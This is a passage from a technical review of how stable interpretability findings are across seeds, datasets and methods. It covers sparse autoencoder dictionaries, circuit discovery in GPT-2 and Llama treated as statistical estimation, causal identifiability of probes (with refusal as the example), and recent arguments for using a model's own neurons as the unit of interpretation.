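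Other proposals restrict the dictionary directly. Gerasimov and colleagues review methods that tie each direction to typical data points, impose an order on the latents, or assign groups of latents a target activation frequency. These restrictions make the dictionary depend less on the seed, but they can also raise the approximation error because they rule out some dictionaries.

Pooling several runs avoids most of that drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, but this method requires training several SAEs to get one. The brief training also made some latents less repeatable again, which suggests that some of the unstable directions improve the training objective.

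### Different data with the same seed

The data experiment by Ghosh and colleagues comes close to the opposite design, and the share of strictly matched latents rose with the amount of data. Agreement was much higher on a looser test that ignores the 0.7 threshold. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67 per cent of latents after 5 million activations and for 83 per cent after 50 million.

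The looser agreement may be partly due to a shared seed. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs from a ReLU SAE, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely if the initial weights had been different. If two runs start from the same random directions, their latents may still match recognisably even if the data do little to determine them.

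A shared seed can also hide non-identifiability. If two dictionaries fit equally well, the same starting point may lead every run to the same one. Training on several samples with several seeds each would measure both terms of the variance. Five samples with five seeds each require 25 runs, which is feasible for a small model.

### Circuits as estimates

Instability also affects methods that don't learn a dictionary, such as circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of components and the connections between them (edges) that produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as statistical estimation with three stages: scoring each edge on each input, averaging the scores and selecting the edges to keep.

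The score comes from an intervention. In the "greater-than" task, for example, a model has to continue a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. A researcher runs the model on a prompt x and on an altered version x′, then reruns x with a single edge set to its value from x′. The effect of edge e is

S(e, x, x′) = output with e taken from x′ − output on x

where "output" is a measure such as the probability the model gives to correct years. For a given pair of prompts, a researcher can compute this number exactly. The target of circuit discovery is its average over all relevant prompts,

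μₑ = average of S(e, x, x′)

and the estimate of μₑ is the average over the prompts in a dataset.

Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.5). This variation comes from the model itself, because an edge can matter more for some sentences than for others.

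Exact scores require a separate model run for every edge and prompt, so researchers mostly use approximations. One of these, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the output. With EAP, the coefficient of variation was often above 1.

Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise. The relative error of a mean over n independent prompts is the coefficient of variation divided by √n, so with 100 prompts the error is about 5 per cent for exact scores and 10 per cent for scores with a coefficient of 1. But selecting edges can turn small errors into structural differences. Suppose two edges have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one can be selected. With a coefficient of 1 and independent errors, the edges are ranked in the wrong order 36 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and almost never with 10,000.

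Using more prompts does not remove the systematic part of the approximation error. If the output is m² and the intervention changes m from 1 to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient at m = 1 is 2, so EAP estimates the effect as −2 on every such prompt. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over the path from 1 to 0, which gives the correct value of −1 here but requires more computation.

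### How far the circuits moved

Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B), with three ways of changing the data:

- Bootstrap: draw 100 datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeat the whole procedure on each.
- New datasets: generate fresh prompts for the same task.
- Paraphrasing: reword the prompts.

They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

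| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Edges in common, for circuits of equal size | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

The bootstrap changed the circuits most, which is surprising because it is meant to imitate drawing new samples, so new datasets of the same size should cause about as much variation. The averages may cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, a task on which the Llama circuits had errors of about 0.75. The table shows that resampling matters, but it does not reliably rank the three kinds of change.

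The method's settings could matter even more than the data. On the greater-than task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so the usual test of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either one.

Some of the instability may be specific to circuits that reproduce the full model's behaviour poorly. On a task that involves identifying the right name in a sentence, the Llama circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on about 70 per cent of inputs.

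The variation has several sources, and a larger dataset helps with only some of them:

| Source of variation | Does a larger dataset help? |
|---|---|
| Different effects on different prompts | The effects still differ, but their average becomes more precise |
| Random noise from the fast approximation | Yes, by averaging |
| Systematic error of the fast approximation | No; exact scores or a better approximation can |
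| Edges close to the selection threshold | Yes, unless their true effects are equal |
| Choice of altered prompt x′ | No, because it changes μₑ itself |
| Several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well | No |

These answers come from the formulas, because the resampling experiments do not vary dataset size. Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with the existence of several equally good circuits but does not prove it. They suggest reporting the Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

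### What the estimate is an estimate of

A bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies around its own average, but that average may not be the quantity the researcher wanted to measure. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that before estimating anything, researchers should state the target quantity, or estimand, and show that it is identifiable from the evidence. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value.

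Joshi and colleagues illustrate the argument with refusal, using three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Question | Evidence | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations at this layer correlate with refusal? | A probe predicts refusal | That the layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Interventions over a set of prompts | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new jailbreaks |
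| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | An answer for that same prompt under the change | That the change works on other prompts |

Even if a probe predicts refusal perfectly on every sample, its accuracy does not show whether the probed activations contribute to refusal. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, and the probe would be just as accurate in that case. More labelled prompts would make the estimate of the correlation more precise, but would not show whether it is causal. Intervening on the probed activations would help to answer that question.

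The same reasoning applies to the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. According to Joshi and colleagues, SAE training supports the claim that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations, but researchers often want to claim that those directions are the model's unique concepts. Identifying the concepts takes extra assumptions or different data. One method Joshi and colleagues describe, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment changes in some pairs and topic in others, but not if the two always change together, however many pairs there are.

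A probe or an edit that works may not always need such a guarantee. Joshi and colleagues cite the recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results on a task. They see identification as a complement to this, because it gives the conditions under which a success should carry over to new data. That seems right for monitoring a deployed model, where the data distribution will change. Held-out accuracy may be enough for a tool tested on the same kind of data it will be used on.

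They also seem too pessimistic about the third level in one respect, when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with a specified edit, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Méloux and colleagues get their exact effects by rerunning the model this way. It is harder to show which concept the edit changed.

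### Using the model's own neurons

One way to avoid the variation between fitted dictionaries is not to fit one. The hidden units of an MLP, its neurons, already form a set of directions. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output weights wᵢ, the output of an MLP with M neurons is, apart from any bias,

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_M w_M

Neurons' directions and activations come directly from the model, so there is no dictionary to estimate, no encoder to approximate a solver and no seed to vary. The sum over all M neurons is exact. Researchers mostly abandoned neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated things, but several studies in 2026 argue that this was premature.

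In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

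*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

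Fixed directions remove estimation error from the dictionary but can leave a large approximation error. If a concept's strength is the sum of the activations of ten independent neurons with equal variance, the best single neuron has a correlation of only 0.32 with the concept, and more data cannot change that. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

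Approximation error also appears when researchers keep only the most active neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, on each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons they studied, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this keeps 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer and leaves an always-active expert untouched. Across all layers, that adds up to thousands of neurons per token. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 235 latents per token in total, though with a substantial reconstruction error.

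The same post reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within that 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. An explanation limited to a fixed number of neurons would therefore probably lose more in larger models.

The number of neurons in a circuit for a single behaviour may be manageable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. The choice of neurons still depends on a dataset and a scoring method, so these circuits need the same resampling tests as any others.

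Describing what a neuron does also involves estimation. Tigges and colleagues generated descriptions that predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, a language model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The remaining 27 per cent includes both what a short description cannot express and errors in writing and applying it, and more examples could reduce only the errors.

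In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) doubt that neurons are the right units, because each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They add that even perfectly interpretable units would communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are units, so two unrelated units can have a large weight between them. A researcher who reads connections from the weights may then find one that the model never uses.

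In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. A classifier can combine many neurons to match a labelled concept, which would give it an advantage in detection if such concepts rarely correspond to a single neuron.
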